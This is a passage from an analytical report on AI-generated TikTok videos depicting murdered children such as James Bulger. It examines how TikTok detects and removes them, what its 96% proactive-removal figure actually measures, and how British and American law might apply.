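The first known removals followed the Rolling Stone article of May 2023. The account behind the "Rody Marie Floyd" video, @truestorynow, was gone by the time All That's Interesting wrote about it, although the site said similar videos were still easy to find. Al-Sibai reported that both accounts named by Rolling Stone had disappeared, and thought TikTok's moderation might be working after all.

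Neither outlet gives a reason for the removals. The "Rody" video used an invented face and probably complied with TikTok's likeness rule at the time, so TikTok may have read the rule broadly or objected to something else the account had posted.

The clips of James Bulger were a clearer breach. After Fergus spoke to the Daily Mirror in July 2023, TikTok told the BBC that it had removed them and taken action against the accounts responsible. Sky News then easily found a clip that animated a photograph of James. In Newsio's repost of the Sky report, *TikTok 'must apologise' to James Bulger's family over 'harrowing' AI clips*, Kym Darby of the Bulger trust said there had been more than 100 clips and some were still slipping through. Stuart Fergus, who had already reported the videos to TikTok, told the Mirror that reporting them should lead to action but doesn't.

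Two years later the BBC found more clips of James, and TikTok removed the ones the BBC pointed out. Denise Fergus said TikTok had not responded to her own requests. YouTube closed a channel called Hidden Stories for "severe violations" of its rule on simulating the dead. Instagram said it had taken down the videos the BBC found there.

This record probably makes TikTok look worse than it is, because reporters can find only the videos that are still up, not those TikTok blocked at upload. But TikTok should have found the Bulger clips without the BBC's help in 2025. They were an easy case under the rules, they were about one of Britain's best-known murders, and TikTok had publicly promised in 2023 to keep removing them.

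### How TikTok looks for rule-breaking videos

TikTok explains how it moderates videos in its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general. Before a video goes up, software checks its images, audio, title, description and keywords. If the software finds no violation, the video becomes available. If it finds a possible violation, it either sends the video to a human moderator or, when its confidence is high, removes the video automatically. TikTok reserves automatic removal for the most clear-cut violations, such as nudity.

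The software uses several kinds of evidence:

- Image recognition picks out objects such as weapons and hate symbols.
- Audio matching compares the soundtrack with a bank of clips that broke the rules before, including altered versions.
- Similarity detection looks for copies and near-copies of videos TikTok has already removed.
- Provenance metadata, which some AI tools attach to their output under a standard called Content Credentials, shows that software made or edited the file.
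- Large language models, which TikTok says it is starting to use, can interpret what someone says in a video as well as match keywords.

TikTok continues to check videos after they are posted. It may send videos with many views to moderators for another review, and users can report a video in the app. Hundreds of safety organisations have a separate channel for reports. It is unclear whether Victim Support Scotland used that channel when it helped a family get a video removed.

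TikTok does not explain how these checks treat victim videos, so any account of where a new clip of an invented child could get through is inference. Image recognition would detect a child talking, with no weapon or injury. Similarity detection would have nothing to match if the face and voice were new. A keyword list might include the names of famous victims, but makers sometimes change names, and a list that blocked "James Bulger" outright would also block news reports about him. Metadata could prove that the clip was AI-made, but that is not in itself against the rules.

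A language model has the best chance of detecting these videos, since a child describing her own death in the first person is a very unusual script. But a moderator would still have to decide whether the clip broke a rule, and the current likeness rule probably allows an invented face. Some of these videos may therefore stay up because TikTok reviewed and allowed them.

Review of popular videos has a different weakness, because it starts only once a video has a large audience. TikTok doesn't say how many views trigger a review. Two of the Bulger clips drew millions of views between them, so either nobody reviewed them or the reviewers missed the problem.

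Animated photographs should be easier to catch, because many makers use the same few pictures from the news and TikTok's software can look for copies of one it has removed. TikTok also checks uploads for images of child sexual abuse, using shared lists of digital fingerprints compiled by outside organisations. It does not describe any such list for photographs of murdered children. A list would let a family submit the photographs once instead of reporting each video, though it would miss some clips because animation changes the picture.

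### What the 96% figure measures

When the BBC asked about the Bulger clips in 2025, TikTok said that "we proactively find 96% of content that breaks these rules", meaning before anyone reports it. TikTok cannot count the videos it has missed, so this figure does not show that it misses only 4% of harmful AI videos.

TikTok can calculate a proactive removal rate, the share of removed videos that it found before any user reported them. Suppose people post 1,000 videos that break the rules. TikTok finds and removes 480 itself, removes another 20 after users report them, and leaves 500 up. Its proactive removal rate is 96% (480 of the 500 removed), even though half the videos are still up. The table gives two more invented examples.

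| | Found by TikTok | Removed after reports | Left up | Proactive removal rate | Share of all rule-breaking videos that TikTok found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 480 | 20 | 500 | 96% | 48% |
| Many more videos missed | 480 | 20 | 9,500 | 96% | 4.8% |
| Fewer reports acted on | 480 | 5 | 515 | 99% | 48% |

TikTok's rate is higher when it ignores a report than when it removes the video in response, because the rate counts only removed videos. If TikTok didn't answer Fergus's requests and left the clips up, those requests did not lower the 96% rate.

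The rate also does not reflect how many people watched a video before TikTok removed it. It covers harmful AI content in general, so the rate for victim videos could be much higher or lower.

TikTok's California filing gives a second 96% figure, which is easy to confuse with the first. The company says that in 2024, more than 96% of the content its automated systems removed came down before anyone had viewed it. That figure covers all types of violations but excludes content that human moderators removed. It is better evidence of speed, but it has the same gap because it omits videos that the software misses.

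TikTok could estimate how many rule-breaking videos it misses by having people check a random sample of the videos still up. For a rare type of video, the sample would have to be very large or concentrate on true-crime accounts, but even a rough estimate would be more useful than the 96% figure.

### What TikTok changed in 2026

TikTok's newer measures mostly deal with other problems. In July it announced a test of software to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam. The software could work well against the victim videos, since some accounts post nothing else, but the subjects TikTok named were politics, financial advice and medicine, not true crime (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*).

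In November TikTok released a tool that lets anyone check whether an uploaded image or video was made with TikTok's own AI features. The tool looks for a digital watermark (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls*). It would not identify a clip made with other software and, like a label, it does nothing about a family's distress.

At the same event, TikTok announced a likeness detection feature intended to protect creators. The feature detects a particular person's face, but because the murdered children are not TikTok creators, it would help their families only if TikTok let relatives register the face of someone who has died.

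TikTok also has a new operator in the United States, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, which took over on 22 January 2026, according to its own California filing. Most of the filing describes the second half of 2025, when TikTok, Inc. was in charge, so it can't show whether the new operator enforces the rules differently.

### Does British law already cover the videos?

The British government told the BBC in 2025 that such videos are already illegal under the Online Safety Act 2023 "where an offence is committed". The Act requires platforms to take down content swiftly once they know about it, but only if it amounts to a criminal offence.

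A government source suggested an offence under the Communications Act. The source probably meant section 127(1), which makes it a crime to send a message online that is "grossly offensive", indecent, obscene or menacing, if the sender meant it that way or realised that a reasonable person might take it that way. A platform needs only reasonable grounds to infer that the sender committed the offence, not proof beyond reasonable doubt.

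Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, interprets the offence cautiously. Its *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) gives detailed advice only on obscene content, meaning material that depicts atrocious or horrific suffering, such as a video of real torture. Content that is merely "offensive, shocking or disturbing" does not qualify. A clip of a child's face reciting the facts of a murder shows no suffering, and Ofcom says fictional violence will not usually count.

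"Grossly offensive" fits the Bulger clips much better. Ofcom leaves that part of the offence out of its detailed advice because it fears that moderators without legal training would remove too much. But it says a platform should make a judgment when somebody names a specific offence and explains why a video amounts to it. A complaint that cites section 127(1) should therefore get more attention than one that just calls the video sick. TikTok could still disagree, since only a British court can bind it on the point.

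The Online Safety Act also created an offence of sending false communications. Many of the clips contain errors, but the offence requires the sender to know that the message is false and to intend it to cause real psychological or physical harm to its likely audience. The maker who replied to Stuart Fergus would presumably deny both, and if he was in the Philippines, prosecuting him would be difficult.

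Ministers have not closed this gap. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces a written answer from December 2025 on non-sexual deepfakes. In it, the minister Kanishka Narayan said that the Act covers digital impersonation "where it amounts to an existing offence", and gave false statements about election candidates as an example. He also pointed to data protection law, which in Britain protects only living people.

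Even if the videos are illegal, Ofcom cannot order TikTok to remove a particular one. It also does not investigate individual complaints, according to its page *Online safety rules* (2023, updated September 2026). Its job is to make sure that platforms have adequate systems, and it can fine a company without them up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. A parent's complaint can still add to the evidence that a platform's systems are inadequate.

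### Making TikTok keep its own rules

A more promising approach is to hold TikTok to its own rules, which are stricter than the criminal law. The government promised this in 2023, when it told Sky News that the coming Act would make the largest platforms enforce "the rules they agree with their users" and deal decisively with complaints.

Three years later, in July 2026, Ofcom published draft rules for what the Act calls Category 1 services, and it took comments on them until 2 October. SCL's *Ofcom publishes rules for categorised services under Online Safety Act* (2026) names TikTok as one of these services. Companies in this category must enforce their terms consistently and run accessible complaints systems, according to Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation*.

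Such a duty would help the Bulger family more than section 127(1) does, because nobody would have to decide whether an animated photograph of James is a crime. It would be enough that TikTok forbids such videos and repeatedly failed to act on them. But the duty would be only as strong as TikTok's own rules. It would do little about invented faces, and TikTok could weaken its rules to make compliance easier.

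### Should Britain pass a new law?

Kym Morris of the Bulger trust told the BBC in 2025 that the government should amend the Online Safety Act to deal with harmful AI content and pass new legislation on synthetic media. She asked for clear definitions and legal consequences for people who use the technology to cause harm, and said "this is not about censorship".

Jemimah Steinfeld, who runs the free-speech group Index on Censorship, disagreed, though she said she sympathised with Fergus. She thought the videos already appeared to break the law, and said that "if it's illegal already, we don't need regulation here". She also warned that a restriction on AI content could catch legitimate videos.

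Her first argument looks weak because Ofcom's guidance gives moderators little reason to conclude that a typical clip is illegal. Her second is stronger. Similar worries about censorship led Parliament to drop an earlier plan to make platforms remove some "legal but harmful" content, and a broad ban on AI versions of the dead would also cover the avatars that some parents have made of their own children. A narrow law could avoid much of this by covering only realistic simulations, made without the family's consent, of a real victim describing the crime. Lawmakers would still have to decide how to treat documentaries and what to do when family members disagree.

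In 2025 the BBC understood that the government had no plans for a law on AI content posted online. Parliament has since paid more attention to "tragedy trolling", the online abuse of bereaved families. Debbie Duncan, whose 19-year-old son died in an accident in Tenerife in 2024, campaigned for a law after conspiracy theorists targeted her family. *Family seeks Jay's Law to ban 'tragedy trolling'* (Stanley, 2025) reported that Duncan's MP, Sarah Smith, told the Commons the same creators were targeting several families, and that a minister promised the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, would meet some of the families.

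Duncan's petition, UK Parliament's *Require online platforms to remove misinformation targeting bereaved families*, had 18,804 signatures when it closed in May 2026, enough for a government reply but far short of the 100,000 at which Parliament considers a debate. In its reply, which Parallel Parliament dates to 25 March, the government relied on the existing Act. When Smith asked Kendall in May to support a debate anyway, Kendall talked about children's sleep and "doomscrolling" and did not mention bereaved families, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026).

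The law Duncan wants might not help Fergus. It targets organised misinformation and malicious speculation, and a factually accurate clip of James would be neither. A related campaign by the charity Missing People and the Mirror comes closer to addressing such clips, because it asks creators to pledge to reject AI-made fakes. Particle.news' *PM Backs Drive to End 'Tragedy Trolling' as Platforms Face Fresh Pressure*, a machine-written summary, reports that Keir Starmer backed the campaign as prime minister. It also repeats Duncan's account of a troll who lost a YouTube account and was posting on TikTok within hours. The pledge is voluntary, and trolls like this are unlikely to sign it.

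### American law

In 2023 Rolling Stone concluded that the videos were legal in the United States. According to All That's Interesting, no federal law explicitly banned deepfakes made without consent, and families had no clear way to sue.

Congress has since passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025. It requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act protects children whether or not they are famous, but it covers only sexual images, so it does not apply to a clip in which a clothed child talks about a murder.

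The NO FAKES bill, as reintroduced in April 2025, would go further by giving everyone, famous or not, a right over realistic digital replicas of their face and voice. Heirs would inherit the right, and platforms would have to respond to removal notices. For a family whose child died recently, that is close to what Fergus has asked for in Britain. But the right would lapse ten years after the death unless the heirs had kept using the person's likeness in public, which few bereaved parents would want to do. The bill also has exceptions for news and documentaries, and it covers only replicas that people can readily identify as the real person, so it probably wouldn't apply to an invented face.

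State laws vary, and many grew out of efforts to protect celebrities. California restricts digital replicas of dead people whose likeness had commercial value when they died or gained it because of their death. A murdered child might qualify, but the parents would have to argue that the killing gave their child's likeness commercial value. Tennessee's law is simpler for parents because it protects ordinary people as well as celebrities and passes the right to their heirs for at least ten years.

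Winning a lawsuit against a video's maker would not necessarily force TikTok to do anything. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. It has an exception for intellectual property, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether a state-law right over a person's likeness is covered by that exception. A family's chance of holding TikTok responsible could therefore depend on where they sue.
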